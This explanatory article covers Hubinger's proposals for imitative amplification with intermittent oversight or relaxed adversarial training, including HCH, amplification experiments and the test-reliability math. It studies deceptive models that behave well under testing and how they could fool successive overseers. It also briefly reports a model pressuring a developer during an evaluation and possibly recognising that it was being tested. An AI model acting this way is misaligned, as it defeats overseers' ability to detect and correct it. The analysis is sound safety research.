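# Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight or relaxed adversarial training: Hubinger's second and third proposals for safe advanced AI

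## How the two proposals work

In May 2020, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI with current machine learning methods. The second combines imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, and the third combines it with relaxed adversarial training. In both, a person answers questions with help from an AI model, developers train a new model to give the same answers, and the process repeats with the new model as the helper. The person and the helper also inspect the new model for signs of deception. The second proposal has them do this at intervals, while the third also has developers train the model to pass the inspection.

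### Where the proposals came from

The loop is a form of iterated amplification, an idea of Paul Christiano's, much of which he developed while working at OpenAI. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) connected it to DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves and a slow search that uses the network many times to find better ones. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger. Amplification keeps this structure but replaces the search with a human who breaks a hard question into parts and hands them to the model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported experiments with the method.

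Hubinger, who had worked with Christiano as an intern at OpenAI, published *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) on the AI Alignment Forum on 29 May 2020, and a paper version followed in December. He complained that much of the existing literature explained how to choose a good training objective but neglected whether the trained model would pursue it, so he included a safeguard against the model pursuing something else in every proposal. He also warned that each entry was "my version of that approach", which its originators might not endorse. Christiano and colleagues, for example, expected that many applications would learn a reward function from the human-plus-model team and train the model to maximise it, whereas Hubinger's second and third proposals use pure imitation.

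In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, Hubinger said that he worked most on the version with relaxed adversarial training and was probably most optimistic about it.

### The four tests

Hubinger asks the same four questions about every proposal. The question of outer alignment is whether we would like a model that really was trying to do well on its training objective. Christiano and colleagues give user-reported satisfaction as an example of an objective that fails. It looks like a reasonable stand-in for long-term benefit, but a system that maximises it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

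Inner alignment concerns the model that training produces. Training selects for good behaviour on the training examples, and several goals can produce the same good behaviour there. In the interview, Hubinger gives the example of a model trained to reach the end of mazes. The model might be searching for the end of the maze, or for something that happened to accompany the end in every training maze. Developers could tell which only by testing it on a new kind of maze.

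A deceptive model is the worst case of inner misalignment. Hubinger's earlier *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) describes it as a model that tries to appear aligned during training but aims to do something else after deployment. Such a model would have a reason to perform well, because good performance keeps the training process from changing its goal. Ordinary testing is therefore a weak defence, since a deceptive model can give the same answers as an honest one throughout testing.

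The other two tests are about whether anyone would use the method. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI for. Hubinger includes these tests because doing nothing is also perfectly safe in the narrow sense, but it doesn't reduce the risk from everyone else's AI.

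### The training loop

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. He calls Amp the amplification operator. The human might ask M several smaller questions, read the replies and then write an answer. Imitative amplification trains M, over and over, to give the answers that Amp(M) gives:

1. Developers freeze a copy of the current model. This is the target model, the one the human will consult.
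2. The human receives a question, consults the target model as needed and writes an answer.
3. Developers train the new model to produce that answer from the question alone, without the human or the intermediate steps.
4. The new model replaces the target, and the loop starts again.

The loop makes progress only if the human and the model together do better than the model alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the collaboration can be quite inefficient, since even a small improvement gives the next model something to learn from.

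Summing a list of numbers is a good toy example. Suppose the human can only split a list in half and add two numbers. The first model, M₀, handles only lists of one number, where the total is the number itself. To total 3 and 1, the human splits the list, gets 3 and 1 back from M₀, and adds them to get 4. After enough examples like this, the next model, M₁, can total pairs directly.

In the second round, the human can consult M₁, so they add a list of four numbers by asking M₁ for the sum of each pair and adding the two results. M₂ learns to add four numbers directly. In the third round, the human receives the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, splits it in half, gets 9 and 22 from M₂, and writes 31. M₃ learns to add eight numbers directly.

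| Model | Target consulted in training | Longest list | Human steps in the equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | 1 | 0 |
| M₁ | M₀ | 2 | 1 |
| M₂ | M₁ | 4 | 3 |
| M₃ | M₂ | 8 | 7 |

The last column shows how many steps people would have to do without a model. One person splits the list of eight and passes the halves to two others, who split them into pairs and pass those to four more. This takes seven people, each doing one step, which consists of a split and an addition. But during training, the human does only one step for each list of eight, because M₂ has learned to do the other six. After ten rounds, the lists would have 1,024 numbers and the equivalent tree would have 1,023 human steps.

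The example assumes that each model copies perfectly. If M₂ got only 95% of four-number lists right, and its mistakes were independent, both halves of an eight-number list would be correct only about 90% of the time. M₃ would then learn from answers that are wrong for roughly one list in ten. The training questions must also cover the subquestions, because a model trained only on eight-number lists would not help a human who needs the total of four numbers.

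### Why the limit is HCH

If the rounds continued without errors and the process converged, another round wouldn't change the resulting model M, so M would give exactly the same answers as Amp(M). M would therefore answer as a human who could consult M would, the M that human consults would answer in the same way, and so on without end. Christiano calls the result HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an unbounded tree of humans, each able to pass questions down to more humans.

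M₀ doesn't affect the answer when there are no questions left to split before the tree reaches its lowest level. For example, adding eight numbers by repeatedly halving the list takes three levels, and a tree with thirty levels gives the same total.

No real training run reaches this limit, because perfect imitation on every possible question would take unlimited training data and time, and a model large enough to represent whatever the tree would say. A real run yields an approximation that may go wrong in ways HCH would not. Whether HCH itself would be safe or capable enough is a separate question. The construction is appealing because every part of it is a human answering a question, so people can at least reason about it.

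Step 2 needs a person for each training answer, so human time is a bottleneck. Hubinger's *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019) describes a way for the model to replace the human some of the time. A second model, the adversary, learns to predict how good the main model's output will be on each question. When the prediction clears a confidence threshold, the main model's output replaces the human's. The person handles the remaining questions, so human effort goes where the model is weakest. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler method in their experiments. They trained a separate network to imitate how the question-splitter splits questions and combines answers, then used that network to generate most of the training data.

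### The 2018 experiment

Those experiments covered five algorithmic tasks: applying a permutation many times, evaluating a variable defined through a chain of other variables, finding the distance between two points in a network, identifying which labelled tree a point belongs to, and summing a function over every input that matches a pattern. The pattern task is the list example in another form. The input is a string of six binary digits, some of them left open. The splitter fills the first open digit with 0, then with 1, asks for the total in each case and adds the two. With all six digits open, the sum runs over 64 values.

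A hard-coded algorithm, rather than a human, split the tasks and combined the answers. It could look up basic facts, such as the function's value at a single point, and immediately get the right answer. The task size grew from 8 to 64, increasing a step whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. Training ran continuously rather than in separate rounds. The algorithm queried a running average of recent versions of the model, which Christiano and colleagues compare to the target networks of reinforcement learning. Early trials suggested that the averaging made training more stable.

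The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, without ever seeing the correct answers to the full questions. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification called the splitting algorithm between 6,000 times (for the chained variables) and 24,000 times (for shortest paths). If a person had to supply the data, the work would be tedious for amplification but impossible for supervised learning. Amplification saved expert effort but used about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate its own training answers.

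This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable, which wasn't obvious beforehand because the model learns from a teacher built partly out of the model itself. It is much weaker evidence about the uses Hubinger had in mind. Christiano and colleagues say that the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the work, explained that using a real human would have introduced complications and that the team planned to do so later. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed follow-up projects, including one on high-school mathematics.

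The experiment also did not address the inner alignment problem. Nobody tested whether an overseer could catch a deceptive model, and the comparison with supervised learning measured only whether the answers were right. Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model will generally not follow the splitting procedure that produced its training data. This is useful for adding numbers, where a direct method may be faster, but it means that a powerful general system could reach its answers unsafely even if its training answers were produced safely.

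### Adding the overseer

Hubinger's remedy is to have Amp(M) also act as an overseer. The human and the target model inspect the model in training for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. They use transparency tools (methods for reading what a model computes internally) and adversarial attacks (searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour). As before, the target model is involved because a person with a capable assistant should have a better chance of answering a hard question, such as whether a network is deceptive, than a person alone.

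Hubinger sets out both procedures in words and diagrams. M and Amp(M) are his symbols; the rest of the notation below is not. Let T be the target model and Q a training question, and let d measure how far apart two answers are. The second proposal, with intermittent oversight, trains M to minimise the imitation loss:

Loss₂(M) = average over Q of d( M(Q), Amp(T)(Q) )

Hubinger explains in the interview that, for a language model, d usually depends on the probability the model assigned to the text the human wrote. A lower probability gives a larger loss.

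Oversight happens outside this formula, between rounds of training. Whenever the target is about to change, Amp(T) acts as overseer and inspects M, which becomes the new target only if it passes. If M fails, the developers have to fix the problem or find another approach. The overseer might look for deception directly or check for a simpler property that rules deception out, such as myopia, which means choosing outputs by a fixed standard rather than by their later consequences.

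The third proposal moves the overseer's judgement into training itself:

Loss₃(M) = Loss₂(M) + λ · C(M)

Here C(M) is the overseer's estimate of the probability that M will behave catastrophically, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of this estimate relative to imitation loss. Suppose two candidate models both have an imitation loss of 0.20, and the overseer estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe for one and 10% for the other. With λ at 5, their total losses are 0.25 and 0.70, so training favours the first. Under the second proposal, their training losses would be equal, and only the inspection could distinguish them.

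Relaxed adversarial training takes its name from adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and training then penalises the misbehaviour. In Christiano's relaxed version, the adversary can describe a dangerous situation that nobody can construct in advance.

Hubinger argues that with unlimited data, the overseer should not affect the result of training, as long as some model can imitate HCH perfectly and also convince the overseer that it is not catastrophic. He therefore rates the two proposals the same on outer alignment and performance competitiveness, which both depend on what HCH is like. He expects them to differ in inner alignment and the cost of training, because data are finite in practice and the timing of the overseer's interventions then matters.

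## Whether an ideal tree of human advisers is safe and capable enough to imitate

If HCH, the ideal tree of humans, gave dangerous advice, a model that copied it perfectly would give the same advice. If the tree couldn't do hard scientific work, the copy couldn't either.

### Why Hubinger expects the tree to be safe

Hubinger argued for HCH in early 2020, a few months before the overview, using a stricter version of outer alignment. He calls a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest possible loss on it is at least trying to do what we want. He says "trying" so that HCH can count as aligned even though it would still make honest mistakes.

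No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, but Hubinger considers models that do because an objective that works for weaker models may fail as they improve. User satisfaction, for instance, may be a good enough objective until a system can manipulate its ratings. If the perfect model is safe, getting better at the objective doesn't eventually lead to that kind of failure. A model could still go wrong before becoming perfect, for example by becoming deceptive.

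The argument for imitation starts from its known optimum, HCH, which is the ideal tree of human advisers. HCH contains only humans, so any planning or searching in it happens because a human chose to do it. We also pick these humans and can give them instructions, such as never to run an arbitrary computer program whose behaviour they don't understand. Hubinger concludes that there is a strong case that the tree is aligned, although *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds that this depends heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow.

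He thinks approval-based amplification, which trains the model to give answers that a human assisted by the model approves of, lacks this advantage. In the limit, it produces a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximise approval, and those models might learn to win approval with bad answers.

One reader, Ofer, objected to the definition, arguing that any perfect model could be modified to hack the computer it runs on before giving the same answers. Its loss would still be perfect, so no objective that depends only on answers could pass the test. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output. That covers the hacking, but not harm that stays inside the computation, such as simulating a mind that suffers.

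### Can good advisers add up to a bad tree?

Another reader accepted most of the argument but doubted that "just a bunch of humans" was reassuring, because human society is also a bunch of humans and often does things that no intelligent member would have chosen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a sharper version of this point to Christiano in 2018. Suppose thousands of kind people each carry out one small step of a computer program, and nobody sees the whole. Their kindness doesn't affect what the program does, because none of them knows what it is doing. People's good intentions can only guide the consequences they understand, and in a large enough tree the important consequences may be ones that nobody understands.

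Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He claimed only that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and that it should be possible to combine weak agents in ways that add capability without adding those kinds. The method does seem to need such combinations. But this means that HCH isn't shown to be safe just because it consists only of humans, and researchers still have to work out which combinations are safe.

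The tree is also vulnerable to bad messages. William Saunders, who worked on amplification at the research non-profit Ought, described an input that could corrupt whoever reads it, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. The first person to read it might then pass it to others. A milder version of this can happen without an attacker. Someone deep in the tree ignores their question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. If the argument is compelling, each person above them passes it on, whether or not it is true. This is worse than an ordinary mistake, like a wrong sum, because the message persuades people to spread it.

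One defence against corrupting arguments is to show each person too little information to contain one. But people who see only tiny fragments can do little more than follow rules. To solve anything complicated, they would have to act as the parts of a computer, running programs that none of them understands, which Hubinger's instructions forbid. He replied that he thought the humans needed to see a lot of information and was sceptical that the restricted version could do very much. So he accepts some exposure to corrupting messages, and has to rely on the choice of people and their instructions to protect against them.

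### Safe instructions can make the tree useless

Saunders also questioned how much imitation differs from approval-based training. A human in the tree could search through thousands of possible answers for the one they would approve of most, and a model that imitated this human would bring back the problems of approval-based training. Hubinger can forbid such searches, but Saunders worried that many problems can't be solved without them. For example, he didn't know how a tree could find better ways of splitting questions than its members already used without searching for them. Finding restrictions that still leave the system highly capable might take a lot of alignment research.

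He did agree that imitation was more likely to be safe for problems that people can solve by splitting them into parts, without searching. He wanted to use imitation as much as possible and fall back on approval only where necessary. He pointed out that developers can restrict approval-based systems too, for instance with automatic checks that reject any answer outside a known safe class.

Hubinger had said that a ban on running arbitrary programs raised a question about competitiveness, not alignment. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on alignment for many years, argued that if competitiveness doesn't matter, HCH is trivially aligned, because we could instruct everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH aligned therefore means little unless we also say how capable it is.

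Hubinger conceded the point and restated his view, which was that an HCH of actual people given careful instructions would more likely be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to talk about the HCH of a specific human rather than HCH at a given level of capability, because nobody knows what strange instructions that level might require.

This claim is easier to defend, but it gives less support to the outer alignment argument. The proposals need one set of instructions that is both safe and productive, and showing that some instructions are safe and others are productive doesn't establish that such a set exists. Hubinger's reply is mostly an uncertain prediction about which way the tree would fail.

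### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky's main objection is to the copies of humans that the proposals would produce. He raised it in the comments on Hubinger's post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), in reply to Edouard Harris. Harris had summarised the plan using the example of Bob, a trustworthy and clever man. If we can't run Bob's brain on a computer a million times faster, we could train a model to act as he does and run that instead. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would have a faithful copy of Bob until many years after less careful developers had ended the world. He said the copies available before then would be imperfect and would kill us if they were scaled up to do vast amounts of work.

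Hubinger agreed that this was a legitimate response to anyone proposing straightforward imitative amplification. A model that behaves like Bob, with no other guarantee, is "clearly not a safe model to amplify", because its real goal may merely happen to produce Bob-like behaviour. He still thought that amplifying the real Bob would very likely be safe and superhuman. He wanted a model that was actually trying to imitate this ideal, and of a type that could pursue the goal without dangerous side effects. For him, the trained model therefore has to be checked even if the ideal tree is safe.

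In his 2018 criticism, Yudkowsky expects faithful copies to arrive late because imitating someone exactly is often harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a program that beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. If the copy only has to fool a human examiner, it can differ from the original in any way the examiner can't detect. Christiano agreed that his approach couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to train copies that made many mistakes but did no dangerous optimisation, so that a worse copy would be less competent but no less safe.

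Even innocent mistakes add up, though. In the list-adding example, if a copy of the human gets each step wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance of getting all seven steps right for a list of eight numbers is 0.99⁷, or about 93%. The 1,023-step tree for ten rounds would be free of errors about once in 29,000 attempts. For twenty rounds, which take 1,048,575 steps, the chance of no errors is a decimal that starts with more than 4,500 zeros after the point.

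The usual remedy is to do each step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analysed a voting rule that keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

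Applied to the list-adding tree with a 1% error rate, the formula gives these chances of a flawless run:

| Steps | One answer per step | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,023 | 0.003% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1,048,575 | effectively zero | 34% | 99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a small increase in the lead allows many more steps. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Voting therefore works well against occasional slips but poorly against the kind of error Yudkowsky is worried about. If one copy of a model has misunderstood Bob's values, every other copy has probably misunderstood them in the same way, and a vote would confirm the mistake.

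Another problem arises when the model isn't powerful enough to copy its teacher. Dai reported, from a 2019 email conversation, that Christiano saw this as a big problem for imitative amplification. As the human-plus-model team improves, its answers may become too sophisticated for the model in training to reproduce. Training would then find the closest answer the model could manage, but closeness is a poor measure of quality when the model can't match the original. A model asked for a long proof might reproduce the style and most of the words but omit the step that makes it valid. Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and back off whenever the model stopped learning. According to Dai, this worry helps explain why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval-based amplification.

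### Do hard problems split?

A tree of human advisers can do advanced work only if people can split that work into easier pieces. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* treats this as the central question about performance. If a person can always break a task they can't do into simpler ones, imitative amplification should be able to do whatever we want from it. But it will fail at any task that needs an intuitive flash of insight that a tree of humans can't reproduce. The people splitting the tasks would be trained to do it, so an average person wouldn't need to be able to.

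Yudkowsky asked Christiano to consider people who arrive knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop work at the end of that day. He didn't see how any number of them, passing notes, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the error surface curves, unless they were blindly operating a program that understood the mathematics for them. Christiano thought that they disagreed about how far thinking can be split up, and that they should settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment.

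Ought ran experiments of this sort with people. In one, described in early 2020, participants judged arguments for claims about film reviews. Each saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Together they could reject some bad arguments, because somebody noticed an implausible step. But they disagreed about individual steps so often that the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps. Participants also had an easier job than members of HCH would, since someone else had already divided each argument into steps.

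Language models have since done much better on a different kind of task. Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves, the same as the number of steps in the twenty-round list-adding tree. Earlier work had found that when leading models were asked to write out the whole solution, they did well with up to five or six disks, but their accuracy dropped sharply with more.

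The new system, MAKER, used each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to produce one move. Each call received a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confused reasoning, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead. It completed the puzzle without an error.

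This is strong evidence that a very long chain of small steps can succeed despite the model's mistakes, which was reasonable to doubt in 2020. The assumption that errors are independent also held up fairly well. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model got no step wrong both times. But one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason, and a single step that the model usually got wrong would have made the whole run fail.

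It is much weaker evidence about insight. The researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could think of one. Each move also had one correct answer that the system could match exactly, unlike most steps in designing an experiment or weighing an argument. In preliminary tests on multiplying large numbers, another version of the system had models propose and vote on how to split the problem, with promising results. That is closer to what HCH needs, but people already know how to split multiplication problems.

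Hubinger became more pessimistic about capability. In the discussion under his 2021 post, he wrote that he tended to think HCH was not dangerous but agreed that it was "likely insufficiently capable". The standard was demanding, since the task was to design a nanotechnology system powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He suggested training towards something stronger than HCH's answer. For example, a model could look for the hypothesis that best combines plausibility, as HCH judges it before seeing the data, with fit to the data. That might find ideas that no human in the tree would have had, but it gives up the premise that humans do all the searching.

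### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Capability also depends on whether imitation is an efficient way to train. Hubinger was optimistic about this in 2020, partly because imitative amplification is a form of language modelling and so would benefit from every general advance in language models. He also thought that language, broadly understood to include images and video, was rich enough to teach the work he most wanted from a first advanced AI, such as helping to design a safer second one. It probably wouldn't teach fine motor control, but he doubted that this mattered much. One objection is that imitation gives trivial and important examples equal weight. He answered that developers could choose the most useful questions or weight them more heavily in the loss without changing what a perfect imitator would do.

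The main alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, this can be inefficient in complicated environments because the model needs a great many attempts and has to generate new ones as it changes. Hubinger acknowledged that the comparison would not matter if reinforcement learning proved necessary for anything powerful. He considered that an open question, partly because a model might learn to plan and act by imitating humans who already can.

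The objection is that a system which trains itself can surpass people. Amplification needs a human, or a model standing in for one, to work out the answers it learns from. A system with an automatic source of reward can practise continuously and find methods that no human would have demonstrated. AlphaGo Zero, which Christiano compares to amplification, learned by playing against itself rather than from human games. It could do so because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas HCH has to rely on the judgement of the people in it.

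Researchers also disagree about how much of a handicap is tolerable. Hubinger thought a constant-factor overhead was probably acceptable, at least for a team in a race with less careful rivals. Christiano had told Yudkowsky in 2018 that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless.

The strongest models of 2026 use both methods. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, then apply large-scale reinforcement learning, especially to mathematics, programming and long tasks using software tools. Much of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Hubinger was right that imitating language would take AI a long way in intellectual work. But developers train models to imitate existing text rather than people consulting the model, and they rely on reinforcement learning for much of the models' skill at difficult technical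 problems. A company that relied on imitation alone would probably fall behind.

MAKER is a partial counterexample. On single moves of the puzzle, small models without this extra reasoning training had error rates comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models, at lower cost. When people can supply a good enough way to split up a problem, the stronger model's advantage can nearly disappear, but most valuable problems don't come with one.

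Developers could also combine the approaches, as two of Hubinger's later proposals do by adding reinforcement learning to amplification. The resulting model might be far more capable, but because it is trained partly for reward, HCH is no longer its optimum. Its developers therefore could not defend its safety by arguing that a perfect version would only do what a tree of well-instructed humans would do.

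## Checking the model at intervals for deception

Even if the ideal tree of advisers is safe, training may produce a model that copies the tree's answers to serve some other goal. The second proposal trains the model only by imitation, so it relies on the overseer to notice such a model before it is used to produce the next training target.

### What a clean test record is worth

In 2019, Hubinger worked out how much reassurance good behaviour in tests can give. He assumed that a model behaves acceptably in each situation with a fixed but unknown probability p, independently of other situations. Acceptable means only that the model does nothing catastrophic, so an honest mistake counts. He also assumed a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing.

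A model passes n trials in a row with probability pⁿ, so n passes make high values of p more plausible. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the updated density for p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that the next m uses all go well is the average of pᵐ under this density:

∫₀¹ pᵐ · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure:

P(at least one failure in m uses) = m/(m + n + 1)

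After 1,000,000 acceptable trials, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 uses is 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. If people use the model as often as its developers tested it, the chance is almost exactly one half. A popular model will answer far more questions in use than anyone could test beforehand, which pushes the estimated chance of a failure towards 100%. These estimates assume a uniform prior, which Hubinger considered conservative. If it takes two failures to do serious harm, the 1% falls to roughly 0.01%.

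A deceptive model breaks the independence assumption. It behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests, so the trials and the later uses are not samples of the same behaviour, and passing a million tests may be no more informative than passing one. Hubinger also considered a deceptive model that couldn't tell tests from later uses and could only misbehave at random. The estimate for that model is m/(m + n), practically the same as for an honest but unreliable one. The extra danger therefore comes from the model's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

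Developers already have trouble ruling this out. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and the institute agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have known they were being evaluated. This doesn't show that any of them is deceptive in Hubinger's sense, but it does show that a better test score is weak evidence against deception.

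### How strong is the overseer?

Hubinger thinks the timing of inspections matters a great deal. His first proposal has people inspect a reinforcement learning model once, after training. He expects this to catch a model that picked up the wrong goal by accident, but probably not a deceptive one, because the inspection tools would have to work on a model that was trying to trick them. Inspecting the model whenever the target changes gives the overseer a chance to find deception as it starts, before the model gets good at hiding it.

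The schedule also guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as the target model, since the human can pass on the target's answer unchanged whenever they have nothing to add. This guarantee is limited because the overseer has to inspect the new model, which may be stronger than the target. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* explains that the new model might compress what the target does into something more efficient, and that the method needs this compression to be competitive.

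In the list-adding example, M₂ can total four numbers, so a human who splits a list once and consults M₂ can total eight. Developers train M₃ on lists of eight. If M₃ learns a general method of addition, it may also be able to total sixteen numbers, which is more than the human and M₂ can do in one step.

A commenter on the original post asked whether there was a guarantee, because two consecutive sentences seemed to contradict each other. Hubinger replied that the sentences compared different things. The overseer is at least as strong as the target, but the model might be stronger or weaker than the target, so this doesn't establish whether the overseer is stronger than the model. Even a stronger overseer might fail, because hiding deception could be easier than finding it. Hubinger thinks this depends mostly on how good the transparency tools are.

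### Searching back through saved versions

The overseer might not notice a problem until several rounds after it began. Hubinger suggested keeping the intermediate versions so that a human could search back through them with help from an older model they trust.

Suppose the developers have saved eight versions and the eighth fails inspection. The overseer checks version 4, which passes, so the problem started later. The overseer then checks version 6, which fails, and version 5, which passes. Version 6 was therefore the first bad one, and the developers can go back to version 5 and change the training from there. With sixteen versions, the overseer would need four checks instead of three.

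The search works only if the old overseer can still detect deception in every version it inspects. Hubinger's condition concerns how many rounds it takes before a new model can fool the old overseer, which may be more than it takes for a model to become deceptive. A deceptive version does no lasting harm if the overseer can still recognise it. But nobody knows how to measure in advance how many rounds it takes to fool the overseer. If it took five, version 8 might pass inspection and the search would never start.

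The scheme also assumes that models change gradually during training. One critic pointed out that people sometimes jump straight to a solution, so a future training algorithm might do the same. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods did not change models gradually. He also accepted that the earliest models would be too weak to help much with oversight, and that the human would have to understand them mostly with interpretability tools.

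Daniel Kokotajlo raised a problem that gradual change doesn't solve. Suppose the new model realises that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this. The human then asks the previous version to help examine it. While studying its successor, the previous version may realise the same thing about itself and make the same decision. The human would then be relying on a deceptive helper, and the same thing could happen with an even older version.

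Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. He replied that a model that would become deceptive if it realised something is already misaligned, because it is honest only because it hasn't realised it yet. The overseer would have to detect this in advance, which he said could be quite difficult. As a solution, he suggested that the overseer verify that the model is myopic, since a myopic model should never conclude that deception is a good strategy.

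### Myopia

For an imitator, being myopic means giving the answer closest to HCH's, whatever the consequences. A deceptive model cooperates now so that it can do something else later. *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), another of Hubinger's posts, argues that a myopic model has nothing to gain from this, because it doesn't consider what happens later when it chooses an answer.

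Hubinger wanted a property that an overseer could find in the model's workings, because inspecting the model might be enough to verify a claim about its mechanism, while verifying a claim about its behaviour would require testing every possible input. He had in mind a barrier inside the model's planning. The model searches for the best answer to the question it is given, and the barrier keeps that search from optimising anything outside the question.

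Hubinger did not think myopia was sufficient by itself. A myopic model can still aim at the wrong target, so developers would also need a safe target, such as the human-plus-model team, and a defence against ordinary misalignment. While working on an answer, a myopic model might also search for a strategy or a smaller program that is not myopic. Hubinger hoped the overseer could check that every such search was restricted to myopic results.

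Hubinger argued that myopia makes the model more useful here, although limiting a model's goals usually makes it less useful. Once the new model is the target, its replies will affect what the human writes, so a non-myopic model could try to make the human easier to predict. Asked for the total of 5, 9, 2 and 6, it might return a blank, because then it would only have to predict what the human writes unaided and not how the human reacts to its answers. A myopic model would say 22. The useful behaviour here is also the safe one, but Hubinger warned that without verification a capable model might only pretend to be myopic.

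Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied that myopia "feels like it has the wrong shape". He thought deception came from a model's incentive to gain power, so he would rather verify that the model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its goal. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. Another researcher, David Krueger, noted that developers would then have to balance the penalty against the goal correctly. Hubinger answered Turner with the blank-output example. He accepted that myopia could greatly handicap a system that learns human values and acts on them, but not one that imitates a human consulting it.

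Abram Demski, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that even a system with a very short horizon could be dangerous. A system whose goals covered only the next second would use up all the world's resources in the first half of that second if doing so helped in the second half. He also distrusted the general strategy of changing a system's goals to remove its motive for causing trouble, because it requires people to predict how something smarter than they are will get around an obstacle.

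Demski's example counts against myopia understood as a short time horizon, but less against Hubinger's version, in which the model doesn't choose by consequences at all. After reading Hubinger's reply to Turner, Demski said there was something subtle about the meaning of "myopia" and that he would think about it more. His broader worry remains, because an overseer can't verify a property that nobody has defined precisely.

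In 2020, a reader asked Hubinger whether myopia was a mathematical property that an algorithm could check, or whether a person would have to judge it from a transparency tool's output. Hubinger said that nobody really knew, so his reply on the cascade depends on a test that did not exist. He guessed that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but thought that finding out would take better tools, better definitions and a better understanding of the algorithms that models learn.

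### Would an imitator become deceptive?

The test would matter less if imitation rarely produced deceptive models. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a sufficiently advanced model trained to imitate humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever taken complete control of humanity, so a model that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of a human.

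Cohen and Hutter also dispute the standard account of deception, which requires part of the model to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training can change it, and that it will later have a chance to act. They argue that nothing in imitation training teaches these beliefs. Such a part would exist only because it helped to predict the next human action, and it could do that while treating its world as ending when the prediction is complete.

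Their second argument is that if the deceptive part did appear, training should replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. To match the human's answers, some other part of the network must already work out what the human would do, so the deceptive part only has to approve the result every time, and "a rock could do that". It couldn't protect itself, because choosing whether to approve gives it far too little control over how training adjusts so many parameters.

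This is a serious challenge to the assumption that an imitator needs oversight, and it is strongest against Hubinger's second proposal, which rewards a model only for matching an answer. The simpler argument, based on what humans have done, applies less well to amplification. One reader objected that no human has ever had the power to dominate everyone else, so the historical record is little evidence of what a human would do with that power. Amplification is meant to produce a system that can do what no single human can, so the record doesn't cover such a system either.

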